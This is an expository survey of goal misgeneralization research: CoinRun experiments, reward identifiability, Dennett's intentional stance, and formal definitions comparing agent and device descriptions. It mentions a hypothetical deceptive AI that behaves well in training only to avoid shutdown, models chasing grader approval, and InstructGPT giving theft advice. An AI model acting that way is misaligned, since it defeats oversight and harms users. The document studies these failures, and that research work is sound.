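# How Goals Are Attributed to Agents in Goal Misgeneralization Experiments

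## Two goals that fit the same training behavior

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system stays competent in a new kind of situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The resulting poor score is easy to observe, but researchers must infer which goal the system pursued. This inference is a *goal attribution*, and in most of the experiments it is based almost entirely on the system's behavior.

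*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to show the failure, which it called an "objective robustness failure". A revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), used the present name. The group worried that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can steer toward outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the designers' standard, whereas an incapable agent does harm only by accident.

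The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and has its behavior adjusted so that it collects more of them. The *reward function* is the rule that scores the behavior. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in a given situation. The reward function is part of the training setup, and the finished policy can run without it and doesn't have to contain any representation of the reward.

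### CoinRun

The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it at OpenAI to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the number of levels is practically unlimited. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

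Koch, Langosco and their coauthors trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin in its usual place. Then they tested it on newly generated levels where the coin was in a random but reachable spot. Such a change between training and test situations is called a *distribution shift*. This one was mild, since the game otherwise looked and worked as before. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin, picking it up only when it happened to be in the way. Koch and colleagues thought this clearly showed that the agent had learned to "reach the far right end of the level" rather than to go after the coin.

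Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. That score alone could be mistaken for the score of a moderately skilled coin-seeker, so they wrote a simple comparison program that cycles at random through three rightward moves. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. They suggest that the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come only from dodging monsters and not getting stuck. They also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

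That comparison is a little loose because the crude program and the trained agent differ in skill and perhaps also in aim. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran a cleaner control in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained their own CoinRun agent, then made the coin invisible, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Since its skill was the same in both conditions and only the coin's visibility changed, it is hard to argue that the agent was steering by the coin.

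### Why training leaves the two goals level

The reward function R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. R is the *intended goal*. R′ is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behavior in training. Armstrong and colleagues point out that R and R′ are equal as long as the coin sits at the right-hand end, so a policy that is best for one is best for the other. Two goals are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same behavior in every situation observed so far. "Get the coin" and "go right" are observationally equivalent across all 100,000 training levels, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change that.

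A later formal account, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, makes the idea exact one level at a time. Let V^R(π; θ) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that policy π can expect on level θ under goal R. A level is "non-distinguishing" when

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

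that is, when every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. The condition runs in one direction on purpose. What matters is whether a policy that chases the proxy ever pays for it during training, and on such a level it never does.

Their first theorem shows that the equivalence need not even be perfect. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a fraction α of training levels do tell the goals apart. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. Real training stops somewhere short of the best possible policy, say within ε of it, and if α is no larger than ε, the proxy-chasing policy is good enough to be where training stops. The theorem establishes that this outcome is possible. It leaves open how likely it is. (To see how stable the CoinRun failure was, Koch, Langosco and their coauthors also trained agents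 with a few randomly placed coins.)

So something besides the reward determined which policy the agent learned. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others, and to chance effects such as the random numbers from which training starts. For CoinRun, Koch and colleagues offer the plausible guess that the agent learned to go right because the actions required are so simple, just pressing right as much as possible.

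An observer who tries to infer the agent's goal from its behavior has much the same problem, which a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the observer gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the agent pursues the coin and that it pursues the right-hand end. Under either hypothesis, the agent has a 98% chance of completing a training level. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under the two hypotheses. That ratio is 0.98/0.98 after a completed level and 0.02/0.02 after a failed one. Both equal 1, so the odds are still even after a thousand training levels.

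Now he watches one test level, in which the coin lies on a ledge a short detour from the direct route. An agent seeking the coin would miss it only 5% of the time, perhaps by misjudging the jump, while an agent seeking the right-hand end would miss it 80% of the time. The agent misses the coin. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. This moves the odds from even, where a thousand uninformative levels would have left them, to 16 to 1 in favor of the right-hand end, a probability of about 94%. A second such level with the same result would raise the odds to 256 to 1, if it counts as independent evidence.

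An observer who started at 9 to 1 in favor of the coin, perhaps because the designers had told him that the game was about coins, would still be at 9 to 1 after the thousand training levels. None of his confidence would come from the agent's behavior. After the first test level, his odds would be 16 to 9 in favor of the right-hand end, or about 64%.

The 16 to 1 figure compares only the two hypotheses on the list. "Keep moving right, wherever that leads" also predicts that the agent will pass the coin by, and the test level supports it exactly as much as "reach the end". Separating those two took a further experiment, with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The test level gives the same support to a description that mentions no goal, such as "press right, and jump when something is in front of you". This literature calls a system described in this way, by a direct rule from inputs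 to outputs, a *device*. The randomly placed coin is therefore strong evidence against "get the coin" but much weaker evidence about which rival is right.

The same ambiguity arises outside arcade games. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to find a single rewarded object in a maze, and note that the training objective does not constrain what such an agent does when it meets two unfamiliar objects at once. In language models, the proxy can be the grading process itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, begin with CoinRun and then describe the same equivalence in models trained against an automated grader. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims at the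 intended result. The usual remedy is to add training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, but this may fail here because a model that correctly anticipates the grader also collects high reward in the new situations.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward function behind an agent's behavior, for instance to learn what a human driver cares about by watching her drive. Researchers in that field have known from the outset that in any one environment, infinitely many reward functions may fit the same policy. Koch and colleagues compared this ambiguity to the one in CoinRun. For the details they relied on Amin and Singh (2016), who sort the ambiguity into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

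Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity *representational*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the best behavior unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an observer who can't tell which set the agent has is missing nothing. Amin and Singh also include the awkward case of a reward that is the same in every state. Any behavior is optimal under such a reward, so no observation can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

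The other kind is *experimental* unidentifiability, where two reward functions fit the behavior seen so far but would call for different behavior somewhere else. Amin and Singh's example is an agent in a grid of squares that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations predict the same steps in the original maze, but rearranging the walls can distinguish them. In one rearranged maze, the agent's path shows that y is also rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

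CoinRun's ambiguity is experimental. Whether the coin is worth 1 point or 10 doesn't affect what the agent should do, but whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end does, and placing the coin randomly exposes that difference, as moving the walls did. Amin and Singh also prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover the reward function to any desired precision, up to the harmless rescalings. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The method first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. Then, for each remaining state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the gamble's odds until they determine that state's value.

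Amin and Singh's result depends on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward function in every environment it meets. Experimenters studying goal misgeneralization cannot assume this of a trained network, because part of what they want to find out is whether it has any one goal that carries over from setting to setting.

Later theory is less encouraging about applying an inferred goal in a new environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a reward function inferred from behavior in one environment and used in another, where actions lead to different results. They prove that, under the standard models of how behavior reflects reward, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to recommend the right behavior in the new environment, even if the change is slight. For example, if an action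 leads to either of two outcomes with equal chances, behavior reveals only the average of their rewards, which no longer determines the action's expected reward once the chances change. The theorem doesn't apply directly to CoinRun, because moving the coin leaves the rules of the game the same and so isn't quite this kind of change. It does show that a goal that fits behavior perfectly in one setting may not be even roughly right in a nearby one.

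### Three judgments

Every reported case of goal misgeneralization, including CoinRun, rests on three judgments: that the agent is still competent, that it is pursuing something, and that this is not the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues write on their conference slides that the policy is capable and goal-directed, "yet it still fails". Shah and colleagues set much the same conditions for their own examples. The system must behave badly in the new setting, visibly retain capabilities there, and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

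The agent remains competent in these cases, unlike in a *capability failure*, where it no longer does anything sensible after the shift. The slides give the example of a CoinRun agent after the experimenters corrupted its view of the game by changing the contrast. In the test with the moved coin, the agent still gets past the obstacles, which is evidence of its competence.

Saying that the agent pursues a goal is a further claim, because a system can act smoothly without having one. To make this claim, Koch and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On their reading, an agent has a *behavioral objective*, a goal it appears to pursue judging from its behavior alone, if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They do not require the goal to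 be explicitly represented inside the network.

To call the agent's goal wrong, experimenters also need to know what the designers intended. In training, the agent received a reward for touching a coin at the right-hand end of a level. The designers wanted it to pursue the coin and considered the coin's position incidental.

Researchers disagree about what justifies each of these judgments. Some think performing a task well is enough for an agent to have that task as a goal. Others require that the goal predict the agent's behavior better than a rule that doesn't involve goals. Critics question whether the designers' interpretation of the reward should be the standard at all.

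## The view that a goal is a task the agent performs well

Shah and colleagues give the least demanding account of goals, on which an agent has a goal in a given setting if it does the corresponding task well there. They took inspiration from Dennett's intentional stance but left out much of it, including some parts that matter.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The original example, from Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), was a chess computer. An opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways. She can take the *physical stance* and calculate what the machine's parts will do under the laws of nature, which would work in principle but is impractical. She can take the *design stance* and follow the program's instructions, assuming the machine doesn't break down. Or she can take the *intentional stance* and work out which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate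 and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make that move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was a human player's best hope.

A decade later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) laid out the method as a procedure. The observer decides to treat the system as rational and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. She then works out which desires it ought to have and predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if the beliefs were true.

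The procedure requires assumptions about both beliefs and desires. Someone who sees a mouse facing a cat at one hole and cheese at another can predict which way it will run only by assuming that the mouse sees the cat and wants to avoid it. Dennett admitted that this is circular, since observers infer beliefs from behavior by assuming desires, and desires by assuming beliefs. For living things, he thought observers had somewhere to start, mainly the creature's needs and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the same point about animals. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at what drives them, so an observer can infer their beliefs from their actions. Researchers have no such list for language models, and they dispute what drives the models have, if any.

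Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. For an agent that earns its reward by touching coins, that would presumably be a desire for coins. He also allows for odd desires, but these need a special explanation. In goal misgeneralization, the explanation is the training history, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training shapes the agent much as natural selection shapes animals, except that here it suits the agent equally well to two goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

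In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether such a system really has beliefs and desires. His definition required only that one can predict the system by ascribing them, and he didn't mind if people preferred to speak of "belief-analogues". By 1981 he held the stronger view that any system this strategy predicts reliably, and over a wide range of behavior, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires. A later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that this holds of a system "whatever its innards".

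One objection is that this makes having a mind depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett considers a version from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict Wall Street particle by particle, with no need to treat stockbrokers as wanting anything. Dennett replies that an observer may choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. The Martians would therefore be missing something real. A Martian might calculate the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and fail to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

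Philosophers call this family of views *interpretationism*. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation with a model as a separate agent, so a single model can have different desires in different conversations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that the view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

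### From prediction to performance

Shah and colleagues begin their definition with capability. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch, is enough to make it do the task well there. Tuning includes rewording a language model's prompt and further training on a small amount of data. They call this definition provisional.

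A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without tuning. These goals are the capabilities it displays untuned. A *training goal* is a goal consistent with the model's behavior in training, and a *test goal* is one consistent with its behavior in the test. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both training goals, but only "reach the right-hand end" is a test goal.

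Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model's behavior in the test fits some other goal but not the intended one, even though the model still has the capabilities the intended goal requires. Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" uses three conditions to choose examples, and they are a little more informal than its definition of goal misgeneralization. The conditions are misgeneralization, robust capabilities and attributable goal. The third requires a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task.

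Unlike the intentional stance, this view leaves out the agent's beliefs and bases goals on how well the agent performs a task, rather than on how well the goals help predict its behavior. For example, if a chess program loses every game, Dennett could still say that it is trying to win, provided that this assumption, together with the program's poor information about the position, helps an opponent predict its moves. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the program's behavior isn't consistent with the goal of winning, because it doesn't win.

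Other formal work still attributes beliefs to the agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses POMDPs, a standard class of decision problems in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. To interpret a system as an agent, one has to map its internal states onto probabilities about the hidden facts, then check that the system works in a way consistent with a rational agent that has those beliefs and some goal. For a neural network, this is much harder than counting how many apples it picks up.

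### Four cases

In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid collecting apples, worth 1 point each, while monsters chase it. It loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster. The agent can also pick up shields, which are worth no points, but if a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

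Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They then ran each agent for 200 steps, averaged the results over 100 runs, and compared how many apples and shields the agents collected. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes had rarely encountered a grid without them. Later in the 200-step runs, the agents have often destroyed all the monsters, but the 25-step agent keeps collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behave almost exactly alike. Once the monsters are gone, both collect shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random.

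Shah and colleagues describe the short-trained agent's goal as "collect apples and shields". They also describe a spectrum of training goals, from preferring shields only while monsters are present (the intended goal) to always preferring them, and they place the agent's test goal somewhere in the middle. There is good evidence that the agent overvalues shields, but it is less clear that it is near-optimal at anything. Scoring it on "collect apples and shields" would require deciding how many apples a shield is worth, and the experiment compares the agents with each other, not with the best possible total. One could choose the exchange rate that makes the agent look best, but that would make a near-optimal score rather easy to achieve.

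In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when there are more of them, and very slowly when none are left. The intended goal is to chop sustainably. There is no separate test, because the agent keeps learning for as long as it runs and the environment never resets. To fit this into their scheme, Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data.

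The experiment ran the agent in 256 copies of the environment and tracked the reward per step, the number of trees, and the agent's "affinity" for trees, on a scale where 0 roughly matches random movement and 1 matches always going for the nearest gain. At first the agent chops so rarely that ten trees are usually standing. As it improves, reward rises, until it chops even when only one to three trees remain and clears most of the environments completely. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent learns to chop when there are seven or more trees and to leave them alone when there are six or fewer. In other runs, where no tree could return once the last one was gone, the agent still wiped them out and could not recover.

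When the agent's reward reaches its early peak, Shah and colleagues attribute to it a goal close to "chop trees as fast as possible". Until then, getting better at chopping had always increased its reward. But an agent would also clear the grid if it wanted as many trees as possible over the long run and believed they would grow back as quickly as they always had. This explanation fits the later recovery at least as well as Shah and colleagues' does. A definition of goals that leaves out beliefs can't distinguish a wrong aim from a mistake about how trees grow.

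Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking a user for the unknown values. The "training" consisted of ten example dialogues in the prompt, each with exactly two unknowns. The test expressions had zero to three unknowns. The experimenters measured how likely each type of response was at each point in the dialogue, and called a question redundant if Gopher already had the information needed to compute the answer.

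The prompt told Gopher to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher behaved correctly with one or three unknowns, but with none it asked redundant questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8. The attributed goal is to ask the user at least one question before answering.

This clearly shows that Gopher could still do the arithmetic but didn't do the task as intended. It is weaker evidence that Gopher had a goal. "Ask at least one question, then answer" almost just describes what Gopher did, and all ten examples had started with a question. The attribution has some content because Gopher asked for the right number of values with one and three unknowns, so it had learned more than "ask two questions".

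OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. Its developers published an exchange in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gives detailed advice. Shah and colleagues took no measurements of their own. They speculate that the model was given few harmful questions during this training, so the goal "be informative, even when harmful" fitted the training as well as the intended goal did.

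Shah and colleagues list this case as only a possible example, because the developers had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The raters may therefore have preferred answers like this one. If so, the model learned what the training rewarded, and the fault lay in the reward. One of the developers told Shah and colleagues in correspondence that he or she guessed the ratings of such answers were probably quite noisy. The doubt is about the training feedback, which must be correct for a case to count as goal misgeneralization. Observing the finished model cannot establish that the feedback was correct.

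### The case for asking so little

The definition's main attraction is that it applies to systems as different as a small network in a grid, an agent that never stops learning and a language model that learned its task from ten examples in a prompt. Earlier researchers had defined a narrower failure, in which the trained network runs an internal search guided by an explicit objective. To show that failure in any of these systems, Shah and colleagues would have had to find the search inside the network, whereas their own definition only requires them to look at the results.

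Shah and colleagues extend the idea to image classifiers. In one well-known experiment, the photographs of wolves in the training set all had snow in them, and the classifier learned to label any photograph with snow in it "wolf". They interpret this as a goal of detecting snow. A user can predict from this description what the classifier will do with a photograph of a husky in winter, though few people would say that the classifier wants to find snow.

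The task a system performs well may be what matters to someone who has to live with it. In one hypothetical case, an assistant learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. It keeps booking restaurants after she has started to prefer video calls. Alice has the same problem whether or not the assistant has anything like a desire for restaurants. The alternative is to settle questions about what goes on inside the system first. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which brings in several competing philosophical theories of representation.

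The scenario that most worries Shah and colleagues is a problem for this definition. They imagine two very capable systems that behave identically throughout training. One does the task as its designers intended, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because it knows that it might otherwise be shut down. If a training goal is any goal consistent with a system's behavior in training, the two systems have the same training goals. To attribute a different goal to the deceptive system during training, one must appeal to what it would do in other settings or to what is happening inside it. Dennett could appeal to what it would do in other settings, since his test covers the whole range of a system's behavior. Someone who assigns goals one setting at a time can't attribute the different goal to the system until it acts on that goal.

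### Any behavior performs some task

The most serious difficulty with this view is that it is easy to find a task that an object performs well. Dennett raised this problem for his own view, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. A rational agent that believed it stood at the center of the civilized world, and wanted above all to remain there, would stay put, as the lectern does.

For trained agents the point has a simple mathematical form. Take any policy π that picks one action a in each situation s, and define a task whose reward is

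$$r_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy π earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can do better. This is as true of a network with random weights as it is of a well-trained policy. If performing some task optimally were enough for having a goal, every policy would have a goal, and there would be no capability failures.

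The problem also arises outside artificial tasks. Shah and colleagues report that one agent got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view of a three-dimensional world upside down. They sensibly count this as a failure of capability, but the agent performs the task "stay near the top of the map" about as well as any agent could.

So this view depends almost entirely on the words "non-trivial" and "near-optimal" in the third condition, and Shah and colleagues define neither. Their formal definition is even looser, since it requires only that the model perform the task "well".

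One might try to define a non-trivial task as one at which random behavior fails. An agent's score would then be its lead over a random agent, as a share of the largest possible lead:

$$\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{best}-\text{random}}.$$

Adjusting the score for what a random agent achieves doesn't help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a randomly moving agent spends 5% of its time near the top of the map, the best possible figure is 100%, and the stuck agent manages 98%. The stuck agent's score is then 0.93/0.95, or about 98%. On the artificial task r_π, a random agent with ten actions matches π a tenth of the time, and π scores 100%. Both tasks are hard to do by accident, so the adjustment doesn't rule them out, even though neither is what anyone means by a goal.

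Dennett's reply to the lectern example is more promising. He says that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern added no predictive power, because everyone already knew what it would do and he had tailored the beliefs and desires to fit. This suggests that experimenters should be able to state the task before seeing the behavior that is supposed to confirm it. Nobody can write down r_π without already knowing what π does in every situation. "Stay near the top of the map" was also stated only after the behavior had been seen. "Reach the right-hand end" does much better, because it correctly predicts that hiding the coin will make little difference to the CoinRun agent's score.

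This reply relies on prediction again, which the definition had replaced with performance. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes *pure* interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them, from *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds further conditions. Dennett's version is supplemented, since it requires the attribution to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Shah and colleagues supplement their version only with the word "non-trivial".

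A recent experiment on beliefs shows how a stricter requirement can work. Smolin and Wilder asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of them the party game Werewolf, where players try to work out who the werewolf is. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. They then tested whether a single number, the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They point out that one number can encode any behavior if the rules linking it to the answers are flexible enough. So they allowed only simple rules, under which a higher degree of belief always makes a given decision more likely, and they used some of the answers to predict the rest.

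For the most capable models, these predictions ordered the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, which suggests that the test distinguishes between systems. However, the experiment concerns beliefs, and most of the decision questions told the model which payoffs or thresholds to use. A similar test for goals would have to limit in advance which tasks can count as goals, and then predict behavior that was not used to choose among them.

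Another way to limit them is to require variety in the behavior. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" in response to Dennett's willingness to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single mechanism covers exactly those cases. They have in common that the animal wants food. By this standard, there is a fair case that the shield-collecting agent has a goal, since it must find its way to shields from wherever it is. The case is weaker for Gopher's "What's 6?", and there is no case for the agent stuck near the top of the map.

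The term "near-optimal" raises fewer difficulties. Researchers have to choose a cutoff, which excludes an agent that heads for every shield but reaches only half of them, even though most observers would say it was pursuing shields. But researchers run these experiments to find agents that competently pursue the wrong thing, so they can reasonably exclude incompetent ones.

Even with a good account of which tasks count, an agent's behavior may fit more than one of them. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-booking assistant that doesn't use a neural network. It learns three weights, for a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, by looking for values that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In one training example, she picks a non-stop night flight that costs 7 over two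 one-stop flights, a night flight that costs 4 and a daytime flight that costs 8. Her weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The assistant happens to settle on weights of 1, −5 and 2, which give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight scores highest. But these weights favor expensive night flights, and when choosing among new flights, the assistant books the one Alice would like least.

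In this case, anyone can find the assistant's goal by reading its program. Yet Alice's real preferences also count among its training goals, because its choices in training were consistent with them. The test also leaves more than one candidate, since a weight of 0.999 on cost would fit as well as a weight of 1, as would many other values. Shah and colleagues note this and, though the difference between those two weights is harmless, accept the general consequence that a system's behavior does not reveal a unique goal.

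Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good, with no further fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly ever matters for human beings, because we have so many ways of perceiving and acting that few interpretations fit everything we do. The thermostat is at the other extreme. If we connected it to different equipment, the state that meant "the room is too cold" could just as well mean that a tank is low on water or that a train is going too slowly. An agent whose whole world is a grid of apples, shields and monsters is much closer to the thermostat than to Alice in this respect.

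## The view that a goal must predict better than a goal-free description

Dennett denied that his lectern wanted to stay put, because ascribing that desire to it predicted nothing new. The same reasoning suggests a stricter test for trained agents, in which an observer may attribute a goal to a system only if the goal predicts its behavior better than a description with no goals in it. To run the test, the observer needs both descriptions to yield probabilities. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out how to do this for any system that receives an observation and returns an action at each step.

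### Agents and devices

Orseau and his coauthors describe a device by a function that maps everything that has happened so far to the probabilities of its next action. They describe an agent by a utility function, which scores outcomes, and expect the agent to choose actions that lead to high scores. Any physical system can be described in both ways, so the useful comparison is how well each description predicts and how much detail it needs.

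They illustrate this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that path, so the device description is better. For the thermostat, neither description is clearly better, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without the program's usual search through future moves. It only reacts to the board, but a description of its reactions would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

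In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett is less willing to attribute a goal to the thermostat. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. A single mechanism explains this, so there is no need to mention 68 degrees as a goal. In effect, Bennett prefers the mechanical explanation when both explanations predict equally well. The AlphaGo example shows that, on this view, a system that never plans ahead can still count as an agent, provided that a goal is the economical way to predict it.

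To turn this into a calculation, an observer lists many possible devices and many possible goals and gives each a prior weight. He then asks how probable the observed sequence of actions, the *trajectory* τ, would be under each entry. The weighted average over all the devices is p_dev(τ), and the weighted average over all the goals is p_agt(τ). Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two groups, so Bayes' rule gives

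$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)+p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}.$$

Because agents can make mistakes, each hypothetical agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over all values from 0 to 1.

The experimenters tested this on a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. They moved a triangle around the grid one square at a time and asked whether its path was better described as that of an agent with a goal or a device without one. The only candidate goals were the four balloons. A device had a rule for each of 24 possible situations, defined by the kind of cell it was facing and its last move.

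Each description's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so a lower score means better prediction. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions scored 18.0 and the agent descriptions 37.5. When it followed the walls, the device descriptions scored 20.1 and the agent descriptions 45.6. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" covers what it did there, though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions scored 11.3 and the device descriptions 18.2. That gap of about 6.9 makes the odds more than 900 to 1 in favor of an agent description. The agent descriptions even predicted better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, since such a distant balloon is hard to reach by accident.

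In another test, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The log loss was 141.6 for the devices and 144.1 for the agents. Guessing blindly among four moves gives a loss of log 4 per step, or 138.6 over 100 steps. Both descriptions therefore predicted slightly worse than blind guessing, and the 92% means only that the four goals predicted worse than the rules.

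### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

David Krueger joined the CoinRun group after its first version appeared and proposed defining goal misgeneralization in these terms. In the resulting Definition 2.1, Langosco and colleagues give every goal R a prior weight, here w(R), and every device d a prior weight, here v(d). The two mixtures are

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d v(d)\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

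A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. The observer can then work out which goal to attribute from the posterior

$$P(R\mid\tau)=\frac{w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}.$$

This says that a goal gains credit in proportion to its prior weight and to how probable it made the observed behavior.

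The definition still needs a rule for how an agent with goal R would behave. One popular rule makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), so probability grows exponentially with score. Langosco and colleagues also suggest training a new agent on R and recording what it does, though they note that this is usually intractable.

Shah and colleagues' account had trouble with an artificial task that rewards a policy for doing exactly what it already does. The comparison with devices addresses this problem because specifying that task takes as much information as specifying the policy. If the priors penalize information equally for tasks and devices, the task has no advantage over the corresponding device, and a network with random weights no longer counts as having a goal just because such a task can be constructed for it.

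Orseau himself checked the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using scripted paths rather than trained networks. One path was the shortest route to the goal in its usual place. Another led to the usual place although the goal had moved, which imitates goal misgeneralization. A third imitated a capability failure by moving at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the one "memorized" route, which it then followed to the goal. The last led to the goal wherever it was.

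| Scripted behavior | Cost as agent | Cost as device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

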